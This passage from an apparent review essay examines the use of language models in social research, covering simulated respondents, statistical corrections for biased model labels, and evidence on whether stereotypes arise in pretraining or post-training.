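Rossi and colleagues also object that text generated by a model is not data about people. Statisticians have long made synthetic data, for example to share census records without exposing anyone, but they build the generator to preserve chosen features of a real dataset and can check the copy against the original. A language model learns to predict text, not to represent a particular population, so researchers usually can't say how its answers differ from those they would have collected from people. Believable answers are weak evidence of accuracy, since people are bad at recognising machine-written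 text. Reproducing famous experiments is also limited evidence, because some of those experiments are disputed and the model may have learned what Western writers believe about human behaviour. Rossi and colleagues also warn against judging models by their agreement with known results, since a model that produced something new would fail that test.

Defenders can avoid this problem by testing surprising predictions on people. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did something similar when they compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of experiments published after its training. But this check needs human data, and Rossi and colleagues point out that data may be missing because people declined to take part or because nobody thought to ask them. Replacing the missing data with generated answers would hide the reason they were missing.

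A defender could also say that simulating people doesn't silence anyone if the study would otherwise not happen. Wang and colleagues partly agree, allowing that simulation may be reasonable for pilot studies, when human research costs too much, or when taking part would distress people. They object most to simulating answers about what it is like to have an identity, because the truth of those answers depends on a person's experience. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a use that avoids most of these objections. Before giving a questionnaire to real people, researchers use simulated respondents to find questions that different groups might interpret differently.

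Researchers can also ask a model to forecast a group's answers instead of playing its members. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had models forecast what percentage of a group would choose each answer, the assistants generally did better than the base models. With forecasts from Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 percent of the answers would have to change to match the real survey, compared with 25 to 27 percent when base models played the respondents. A forecast is presented as an outsider's estimate, and researchers can check it like any other. It can't replace an interview, because it contains nothing in a respondent's own words.

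## The view that bias is a measurement error researchers can correct

Grief-Albert and colleagues could tell how good a model's forecasts were because they had a real survey to compare them with. Defenders of the measurement-error view apply the same idea to research with models in general, arguing that a biased model is usable if people check a random sample of its output and researchers adjust the results for the errors.

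The statistical methods for correcting this bias are old and sound. They largely solve the problem when researchers use a model to label text and trust the people who check its labels. But they can only bring results into line with the checkers' judgement, and they help much less when researchers use a model to simulate respondents.

### Prediction and estimation

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out the most general version of this view in *Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a black box because nobody can write down the statistical properties of a system with billions of parameters and secret training data. They ask what conditions any model must meet for a study that uses it to be valid. Those conditions depend on whether the researcher is predicting or estimating.

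In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to predict a recorded outcome, such as whether a bill passed, and wants to know how accurate such predictions would be on other texts. The study sample must not overlap with the model's training data, since a model trained on text that reports the outcome may reproduce it instead of predicting it. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the first half of descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything written after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

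Researchers can avoid overlap between training and test texts by testing a downloadable model on texts published after its release, or by using confidential documents that were never online. They can also draw a random sample from a complete collection. The model may have seen some of those texts, but it is no more likely to have seen the sampled ones than the rest, so the test is fair for that collection. A test on a collection of past bills, for example, would not show how well the model predicts what happens to next year's bills.

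In an estimation problem, the model's label replaces a measurement that a person could have made, and the researcher wants an average, a difference between groups or a regression coefficient. Studies that label interviews or posts usually involve estimation problems. Overlap is easy to deal with here because researchers often have the whole collection, but the model's errors are difficult. Ludwig and colleagues prove that uncorrected labels are safe for every possible question only if the model reproduces the human measurement on every text. Since no model does, they say researchers need a validation sample, a random sample of texts with human reference labels.

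### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose researchers interview refugees and members of the host community, then use a model to compare how many people in each group express hope for the future. The true figure is 40 percent in both groups. The model has no false positives, but it identifies 90 percent of the hosts who express hope and only 70 percent of the refugees who do, perhaps because refugees use expressions that are rare in its training text. The researchers would therefore find that 36 percent of hosts and 28 percent of refugees express hope, a gap of 8 points that doesn't exist.

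This model is correct for 96 percent of the hosts and 88 percent of the refugees. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 92 percent, which many researchers would accept. Interviewing more people would only make the error more convincing. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.9 points, so the false finding would look highly statistically significant.

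A less accurate model could compare the groups better. If it detected 70 percent of hopes in both groups, its accuracy would be 88 percent, but its estimate would be 28 percent for each, correctly showing no gap. It would still understate both averages, and it would shrink any real gap by 30 percent.

Ludwig and colleagues give the general rule for regressions in which the model's label is the outcome. The bias in a coefficient equals the coefficient researchers would get if they used the model's errors as the outcome instead. In the example, the average error is −12 points for refugees and −4 for hosts, so the false gap is 8 points. The bias is harder to work out when the label is an explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hopeful people find work sooner. Errors can then weaken a real relationship or create a false one.

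Even a small bias can make a study's confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking the error rate for each category and how the errors affect the final result, instead of average accuracy. Researchers comparing groups would also need the error rates for each group.

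Using several models is not a reliable substitute for human labels. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts for each model, and then measured how the labels related to share prices. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the relationship and sometimes its direction. A researcher could therefore try many prompts and keep the one that gave the desired result. Agreement between models is limited evidence that their labels are correct, because the models learn from much of the same text and are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

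### The correction for an average

The correction adds the average error in the checked sample to the model's average:

corrected average = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)

Here m is the model's label and h is the human label. Each is 1 if the person voices a hope and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the N texts in the main set, which only the model labels. The second covers a separate random sample of n texts, which both the model and people label.

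In the example, let N be 5,000 and n be 250 in each group. In a typical sample, the human readers would find a hope in 100 of the 250 refugee interviews and the model would find one in 70. The average difference is 30/250, or 12 points, which raises the refugees' figure from 28 to 40 percent. For hosts the counts would be 100 and 90, so the correction adds 4 points to 36 and again gives 40. The false gap disappears. Any actual sample will differ somewhat from these typical counts, and the standard error shows by how much:

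standard error = √(variance of m / N + variance of (h − m) / n)

For refugees, the model's labels have a variance of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. The difference h − m is 1 for the 12 percent of interviews in which the model misses a hope and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. The same calculation for hosts gives 0.23 and 0.04. We get the standard error of the gap by adding the squared standard errors of the two groups and taking the square root.

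| Method | Average estimate of the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 8 points | 0.9 points |
| 250 human labels per group alone | 0 points | 4.4 points |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | 2.6 points |

The corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone because the differences between the human and model labels vary less than the human labels, which have a variance of 0.24. Without the model, the researchers would need about 725 human labels per group to reach the same precision. With it, they read about 950 fewer interviews in total.

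The estimate is still fairly imprecise. A 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 5 points either way, so the study could easily miss a real gap of 3 points. Labelling more texts with the model would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Even an unlimited number of model-labelled texts would only reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

Overall accuracy does affect precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance in terms of the shares of positive and negative cases that the model labels correctly, and the variance generally falls as those shares rise. A high accuracy score therefore suggests that researchers can use fewer human labels, but it doesn't show that they can do without them.

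### Two methods and their assumptions

The formula above is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They point out that survey statisticians already knew the formula for an average as the "difference estimator". The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but the basic version makes two other assumptions.

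The correction assumes that the texts people label come from the same population as the rest, which fails if they skip long interviews or those in a language they don't know. It also assumes that the model's labels don't depend on the data in the study. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample both to choose the best model and prompt and to correct the result. Using the same labels for both would break the second assumption, so it is safer to set some labels aside for choosing the prompt.

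A very poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the model in the example labelled refugees' interviews by flipping a coin, the corrected average would still be right over many samples, but its standard error would be about 45 percent larger than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels.

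Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who have a whole collection of documents and want to run a regression. They replace each document's label with an adjusted one:

adjusted label = g + (R/π) · (h − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, R is 1 if a person has labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researchers pick the document for human labelling. The prediction usually comes from a second, smaller model, trained on the human-labelled documents, that combines the language model's label with other facts about the document. In the simplest case, g is the language model's label.

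Suppose the researchers choose the 250 refugee interviews at random from the 5,000, so that π is 0.05 and each error they find counts 20 times. The model detects a hope in 1,400 of the 5,000 interviews. Among the 250 that people check, it typically misses 30, and each miss gets an adjusted label of 20. The total is 1,400 + 30 × 20 = 2,000, which is 40 percent of 5,000. A label of 20 is meaningless for one interview, but the average is right. The method therefore corrects group results but can't identify which unchecked interviews the model got wrong.

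The main assumption is that the researchers know π, the chance of selection, for every document and that it is never zero. π can differ between documents, which is useful for studying small groups. If 4 percent of the interviews in a collection were with refugees, a simple random sample of 250 would include only about 10 of them. The researchers could instead give those interviews a much higher chance of selection, and the formula would account for it.

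Both methods also need enough human labels for the usual large-sample formulas to work. In simulations with bills that trained coders had sorted by topic, Ludwig and colleagues found that 125 labels were enough. But bill topics are fairly easy to agree on, so rarer or vaguer concepts will need more. Desai and colleagues found a published study that checked a model on 50 of 68,000 posts. If 2 percent of the 68,000 were hateful, a sample of 50 would typically contain one hateful post.

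Most researchers keep only the model's most probable label, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities of all the labels can make the corrected estimates more precise. A label with a probability of 51 percent is much more likely to be wrong than one with a probability of 99 percent, and researchers lose that information when they keep only the label.

### When the human labels are in dispute

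The main objection is that these methods treat human labels as the truth, when people may disagree about those labels. Suppose the readers in the example are all hosts and overlook a quarter of the refugees' hopes, perhaps because many refugees express them as prayers. They would record 30 percent for refugees and 40 percent for hosts. The correction would then widen the gap from 8 points to 10, moving it further from the truth, and the confidence interval would not reveal the error.

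Desai and colleagues found that several published studies didn't report how often their human coders agreed with each other, and that others reported only low or moderate agreement.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, go further and question whether human labels should take priority. They chose one labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts per task themselves, using the same instructions they gave to 13 models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the seven clearer tasks, the three researchers agreed with each other at 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the researchers' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29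 and 0.44. Models also tended to disagree with people on the texts that people disagreed about among themselves. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the texts or the instructions are often ambiguous, so a disagreement is not necessarily the model's mistake.

This is good evidence against treating one person's label as the truth, but weaker evidence that researchers can skip the human labels. The three coders had no training and never discussed hard cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. Overall agreement has the same flaw as overall accuracy. The model in the refugee example would agree with perfect coders 92 percent of the time and still produce a false gap.

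Better instructions can remove some of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

Ludwig and colleagues reply that the method needs only a way of measuring the concept that the researcher would accept if it were affordable for every text, not an ultimate truth. The correction estimates the results that procedure would have given. If no such procedure exists even in principle, a researcher could define the concept by a particular model's labels. The uncorrected labels would then be right by definition, but the findings could change with every new model. Ludwig and colleagues would rather compare the model's labels with experts' labels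 and study where they differ, since this helps clarify what the concept means.

But the experts may also disagree with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements of conversations and sometimes reasonably disagreed. The paper gives this as a reason not to use their labels as ground truth.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second round of checking. Two coders label a random sample of texts, and an expert then labels a random subset of it, drawn more heavily from texts where the coders disagree but including some where they agree. The researchers use the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, the standard method gave biased results even when it used the coders' majority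 label, because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same hard texts. Adding the expert removed the bias. The correction still depends on the expert's judgement, so an expert who also overlooked prayers would leave the false gap in place.

Another option is to estimate a separate answer for each group of annotators. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) does this by estimating the average rating each group would give and correcting the model's estimates group by group. The researchers tested the method on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. When they told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to rate the comments as a person with a given background would, its estimate for people aged 50 and over was off by about 28 percentage points. With 200 human ratings in total, the correction reduced the error to between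 5 and 6 points. They also tried collecting more ratings from the groups for which the model seemed least accurate. This slightly reduced the error for people aged 50 and over but raised the average error across age groups from about 4 points to 6.

For the refugee study, this would mean reporting what refugee readers and host readers each find in the interviews. When the two groups interpret the interviews differently, reporting both results is more informative than a single figure and avoids treating the hosts' reading as neutral. It also takes more work, and someone still has to choose the groups.

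Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end. Suppose that 35 percent of refugees' texts clearly voice a hope and another 10 percent are ambiguous, while the figures for hosts are 38 and 4 percent. The refugees' share then lies between 35 and 45 percent and the hosts' between 38 and 42, so refugees could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 7 points ahead. The range reflects the uncertainty accurately but doesn't show which group voices hope more often. The method also relies on human judgement, because people have to decide which texts in a random sample are ambiguous. Researchers then use disagreement among models to help estimate how many of the remaining texts are ambiguous.

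### Why labelling suits the method better than simulation

Researchers who label interviews already have the interviews, so they can select some at random for a person to read and know the selection probabilities exactly. With simulated respondents, the missing measurement is a real person's answer, and researchers have to find that person, who may refuse. The assumptions are therefore most likely to fail for the groups that researchers are most tempted to simulate. Undocumented migrants, for example, may not appear on any list from which a survey draws its sample, in which case their chance of selection is zero, and those who agree to answer may differ from those who don't.

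Ludwig and colleagues treat simulation as an estimation problem and conclude that simulated answers can supplement a sample of real ones but can't fully replace it. Supplementing can be worthwhile for a national opinion survey, where a reasonably random sample is available. They add that the simulation must not overlap with the training data.

Even with a good human sample, the model may add little. The correction improves precision only if the model's answers correlate with real people's, and the demographic simulations by Park and colleagues barely beat guessing the most common answer. Flattening makes this worse. If a model gave every refugee the same answer, the differences between human and simulated answers would vary exactly as much as the human answers do, so adding 5,000 simulated refugees to the 250 real ones would not improve the estimate of the group's average.

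## Whether bias enters in pretraining or in later training

Anyone choosing between a base model and an assistant needs to know which training stage causes bias, as does a developer who wants to remove it. Researchers can correct a model's errors without knowing this. The recent evidence looks contradictory. In one large study, stereotypes formed early in pretraining and barely changed afterwards, but in two others, post-training greatly changed how models treated women, Black people or disabled people.

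The studies contradict each other mostly because they measured different things. Associations between groups and traits come mainly from pretraining. Post-training has more effect on what a model does when given a task, such as which job candidate it picks or whether it makes the scientist in a story a woman.

### Stereotypes form early

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of open models from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, for example one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. These are the scores of OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, on 1,677 pairs:

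| Point in training | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After extra training on selected text | 59.8% |
| After example answers | 59.1% |
| After preference pairs | 59.9% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the total rise in the score came in the first 0.5 percent of pretraining, and post-training did not change the overall score. The untrained model scored 46 percent although it had learned nothing about people, so 50 percent is only a rough baseline for no bias.

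The researchers also used PMI to compare, for each pair, how strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word and with the alternative. From the 2,000th training step onwards, models were more likely to prefer the stereotype where the corpus favoured it, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This link remained after post-training. The evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if models pick up stereotypes from words that occur together.

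The total stayed steady, but some category scores changed. During post-training, the score for race fell from 60 to 56 percent and the score for sexual orientation from 48 to 41, while gender rose from 62 to 66 and nationality from 53 to 58. Some of these changes involve few sentences; the drop for sexual orientation amounts to seven sentence pairs out of 93.

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models. They added random noise to the word naming the group, which disrupted the model's preference, and then restored the model's internal state at one point at a time to see which points brought the preference back. Mostly the same points mattered before and after post-training. States copied from the base model into the assistant restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own, so post-training seems to have left the underlying associations in place.

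The evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that developers need to act during pretraining to remove bias effectively. Ordinary post-training isn't designed to change the relative probability of two sentences, so its failure to do that doesn't show that training aimed at stereotypes would fail. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers tried a test in which models answer questions about people, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters whatever the question. The evidence that bias remains stable after pretraining therefore comes almost entirely from sentence probabilities.

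### Changing the seed or the data

If pretraining is the main source, changing it should change the bias. The simplest change is to the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their seeds. The final scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent on the 1,677 pairs. For stereotypes about physical appearance they ranged from 46 to 65 percent, but that category has only 72 pairs, so some of the spread must be noise. The least biased seed on one benchmark was not the least biased on the other, so developers can't reduce bias by choosing a particular seed.

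The same problem affects comparisons between published models. If one small model scores ten points less biased about appearance than another, the difference may be due only to their random seeds.

The researchers then compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data, with everything else held fixed. The results were inconsistent. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised one corpus's score by 3.7 points and lowered another's by 1.9. Mixing two corpora three to one produced more stereotyping on one benchmark than either corpus alone.

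Yahia and colleagues emphasise this inconsistency, but all four recipes that filtered the same web corpus for educational value lowered the bias scores on both benchmarks. The strictest cut the first score from 59.2 to 52.0 percent, a larger drop than the whole range between seeds, and the second from 61.9 to 60.0 percent. Each recipe was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

However, data with a lower stereotype score can also be less representative. FineWeb-Edu, which uses the same kind of educational criterion, contains almost no African American English. A developer who chose data by stereotype scores alone might produce a model that repeats fewer stereotypes about Black Americans but was trained on almost no text in their dialect.

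### Hiring decisions

Part of the case for post-training comes from a very different test, in which 29 models chose between pairs of job candidates (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*). The candidates were for jobs in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. Their résumés were artificial and stated their gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices, from which the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic affected the odds of selection when qualifications were equal.

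One study compared ten assistants with their base models to isolate the effect of post-training. The advantage for female and Black candidates was about five times as large in the assistants, and the penalty for disabled candidates was two and a half times as large.

These increases are less dramatic than they sound, because the base models chose almost at random and hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Post-training multiplied the effect of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Suppose a model ignores the question nine times in ten and picks a candidate at random. If later training only taught it to answer every time, any small effect would grow about tenfold, although the model would weigh gender against experience as before.

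A fairer comparison divides the effect of each characteristic by the effect of work experience. The last two columns below do this with the researchers' published estimates.

| Candidate | Change in odds, base | Change in odds, assistants | Worth in work experience, base | Worth in work experience, assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.1% | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
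| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the disability penalty shrank by about 40 percent. Using education, grades or skills in place of experience gives the same pattern. The estimates for the base models are imprecise, so the small increases may be due to chance.

Both measures are legitimate, but they suit different questions. The odds of selection matter to a disabled applicant, and they are worse with an assistant than with a base model choosing almost at random. The relative weights matter more for tracing where the bias came from, and they suggest that much of it was already in the base models. The base models may have acquired it late in their training, though, since one of those in the study, Olmo 3's, had already been trained on assistant-style examples.

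Prejudice in the training text alone does not easily explain the direction of the bias. In past experiments with real employers, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones. The models, by contrast, favoured Black candidates slightly before post-training and more clearly afterwards.

Wang, Shen and Thaler think the training examples explain why disabled candidates did worst. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3. Disability came up in 4.6 percent of them, race in 5.1 percent and gender in 5.8 percent. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability came up 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

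This explanation is plausible but untested. An assistant trained on few examples of treating disabled people as equals may be less likely to favour them, but nobody has added such examples and trained again to check. With only three groups, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking. The counts also don't match the order of the other two groups, since race had more of these examples than gender, yet women gained more than Black candidates across the ten pairs of models.

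### The gender a model assumes

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined how a small Olmo 3 model, at different stages of its training, assigns a gender to a person when the prompt doesn't state one. They had it generate 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. A second model classified the gender of each main character, and was right about 90 percent of the time on stories whose prompts had stated the gender.

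The odds that a character was a woman rose to 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. The last increase would raise the share of characters who are women from 50 percent to about 76 percent, or from 10 percent to about 26 percent, depending on the base model's share.

Most of the change came with the example answers. The three estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the later increases are much less certain than the first.

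Some of the first increase could come from the wording of the prompts. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a story to continue, ending with the job title and the word "is", but asked the later versions to write a story. The three later versions all had the same prompt, so they can be compared more directly, but the differences between them are small.

Post-training did not remove the stereotypes about jobs. In the model's output, mechanics and carpenters were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. The base model already overrepresented women, relative to American labour statistics, in nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, so the tilt towards women did not begin with post-training.

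Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones in the training data's example answers and the requests that came with them. Most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern can account for the shift.

That doesn't rule out the data as a source of the bias, however. For the occupations, the researchers classified only the users' requests, but the model learns to write the replies. A modest number of replies about female engineers could matter more than thousands of requests that mention male engineers. Other models also generated many of the examples used in this kind of training, and may have passed on their own tendencies.

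Post-training also affected stories whose prompts stated the gender. Stories about men became considerably more varied in content after every stage. Stories about women became a little more varied after training on example answers, but after the two later stages they were no more varied than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training removed most of an Olmo 3 model's variety. The difference may come from the tasks, or from the low temperatures in many of the story runs, since base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures.

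### Opinions and attitudes

Post-training also changes the opinions that models express. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that the model spread its answers over the options exactly as the group did, and near misses count as smaller errors. These are the scores for an older OpenAI base model and a later model tuned on human feedback:

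| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In this study, the base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, whereas the tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives and closer to rich people than to poor people. People often cite the study as showing that feedback makes models liberal, but the tuned model matched all of these groups, including liberals, less well than the base model did, with the smallest declines for liberals and the wealthy.

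The main reason was a loss of variety in the model's answers. On most questions the tuned model put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and it approved of Joe Biden almost without exception. Real Democrats disagree with each other far more. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers instead of the group's full range of answers, it looked very close to liberals and moderates.

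The annotators may have caused the new tilt, but Santurkar and colleagues couldn't trace the models' opinions to them because the data behind the commercial models was secret. OpenAI had reported that the people who judged answers for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, which fits the tilt. Almost none were over 65, and older people were among the groups that the models matched worst. But the base models, which no annotator had trained, also matched older people poorly. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, behaved much like that company's base models, so feedback doesn't always have this effect.

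Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, made a closer comparison, using base and post-trained versions of six open models. Their prompts described a person from one group who liked, disliked or felt neutral about another, and asked for that person's opinion. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9 percent of the post-trained models' answers. The base models refused 2 percent of the time, while the post-trained models refused up to ten times as often, depending on the prompt.

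An assistant that won't express dislike is poorly suited to simulating prejudice. Post-training mattered most when the prompt called for hostility towards a group of people. When the researchers asked the same personas about cargo shorts, most of the difference between the assistants and the models without post-training disappeared, so post-training had not simply made the assistants worse at role-play.

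The base models weren't always more accurate, though. In a second test, Lyman and colleagues gave the models the backgrounds of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The base models' words were more negative than people's, and post-training overcorrected this, making the assistants' words less negative than people's. Post-training also brought the models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, but further from them in how extreme their words were. People described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, a difference that the base models reproduced and the assistants greatly reduced.

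### Whether the results conflict

Post-training can change a model's default behaviour without removing a stereotype. Suppose that in a base model's stories, 5 percent of carpenters and 80 percent of secretaries are women, and that post-training triples the odds of a character being a woman in every job. Women would then be about 14 percent of carpenters and 92 percent of secretaries. The stories would include many more women, but the odds that a secretary is a woman would still be 76 times the odds for a carpenter. A count of female characters would therefore show a large change that a test of the link between jobs and gender would miss.

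A model's sentence probabilities can also differ from its behaviour because they measure how likely a sentence is to appear in text, according to the model. An assistant may assign a higher probability to a sentence about lazy Italians than to one about diligent Italians, yet never write either when someone asks about Italy. Post-training can change its responses without changing the probabilities it assigns to other people's sentences.

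The results agree in places. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly after post-training in all three model families that Yahia and colleagues examined, and the hiring study found a larger advantage for Black candidates. OLMo 2's score for disability stereotypes was about 75 percent after pretraining, the highest of any major category, and was still 71 percent in the finished assistant. Disabled people were also the only group the hiring models penalised. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the disability score comes from 65 pairs and the two studies used different models.

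The age of the models may explain some of the remaining difference. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. In the Qwen family, the gap between assistants and their base models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These gaps are small, but Yahia and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 and other models of about that age or older, and post-training may have altered those models less than it alters newer ones.

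There is a similar dispute about cognitive biases, the systematic errors of reasoning that psychologists study in people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which training on instructions introduced such biases into models that had lacked them. But a 2025 study by Itzhak and two colleagues, which Yahia and colleagues cite, found that pretraining was the main cause of these biases.

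The remaining disagreement is about where developers should intervene. The evidence favours working on the pretraining data to change a model's associations, although few of the changes researchers have tried had predictable effects. Post-training can clearly change a model's decisions or default assumptions, but it may overcorrect or help some groups more than others.

A good score on a stereotype benchmark is weak evidence that a finished model will label interviews fairly or write balanced patient cases. Researchers need to test the exact version of the model on the task itself.

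### What a decisive experiment would vary

None of these five studies varied both stages of training and then measured several kinds of behaviour in the same models. An experiment that did so could start with two versions of one corpus that differ only in one respect, such as the share of text about disability written by disabled people. Neither version should contain assistant-style examples, which would mix later training into pretraining.

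Each base model would then go through three kinds of post-training. The first would teach it to follow instructions using only mathematics and code. The second would add ordinary safety examples, and the third would also add examples about the equal treatment of disabled people. The first is needed as a control because it would show how much a bias grows when a model learns only to answer the question. The hiring study does not separate that effect from the effect of the safety examples.

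Researchers would give every model the same sentence pairs, hiring decisions, stories and survey questions. If the corpus determines a behaviour, models pretrained on the two corpora should still differ, whatever post-training they receive. If post-training determines it, models with the same post-training should behave alike. The result could also be mixed, with the added examples helping only when the corpus contains enough writing by disabled people.

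With five seeds for each combination, this would take 10 pretraining runs and 30 rounds of post-training. That is feasible for billion-parameter models, since the comparison of data recipes used 25 of them. But models that small may be unable to compare two résumés sensibly. Wang, Shen and Thaler dropped a 3-billion-parameter base model because it so often failed to give a valid answer. The full experiment would need larger models and a budget that few universities have.

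Without training any new models, researchers could first run the sentence pairs on the ten matched pairs of models from the hiring study. If the stereotype scores stayed the same while the hiring decisions changed, that would confirm within the same models that the two tests measure different things.

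## Whether models exaggerate the bias they learn

If 70 percent of the engineers in a corpus are men, a model trained on it might make 70 percent of its fictional engineers men, or it might make 95 percent of them men. In the second case, the model would be adding to the bias in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. Anyone who uses such a model to write personas or patient cases could get badly skewed material from a mildly skewed corpus.

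Models often portray groups in more lopsided proportions than in reality. The evidence that they exaggerate the bias in their training data is much weaker. In the most careful study, most of the apparent exaggeration disappeared once the researchers compared like with like.

### What counts as amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the usual definition. They studied programs that look at a photograph and name the activity, along with the people and objects involved. For each activity, they calculated women's share of the people doing it:

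b = c(activity, woman) / [c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)]

Here c is the number of pictures that show a woman or a man doing the activity. The program has amplified the bias if b is above one half in the training pictures and higher still in the program's labels for similar new pictures. The same test applies to men's share. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 percent in the program's labels, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

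Cooking was an extreme case. The average across activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Exaggerating could make these programs more accurate because they had to give a single answer for each picture. Suppose a program can't tell whether a blurry cook is a man or a woman. It will be right 66 percent of the time if it always guesses "woman", but only about 55 percent of the time if it guesses "woman" for a random 66 percent of such pictures. Zhao and colleagues cut the average amplification by 40 to 48 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the labels as a whole to stay close to the training proportions.

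Pretraining does less to make a language model exaggerate bias, because it rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its corpus. A low sampling temperature or preference training can still cause exaggeration later.

Later researchers have kept the word "amplification" but often compare a model with the real population, or with people's beliefs about who does a job, rather than with its training data. The choice of comparison can change the result. If a corpus contains too few female doctors and a model copies it exactly, the model's share of female doctors will be lower than the real one, even though the model has not amplified the bias in its data.

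### Captions and prompts

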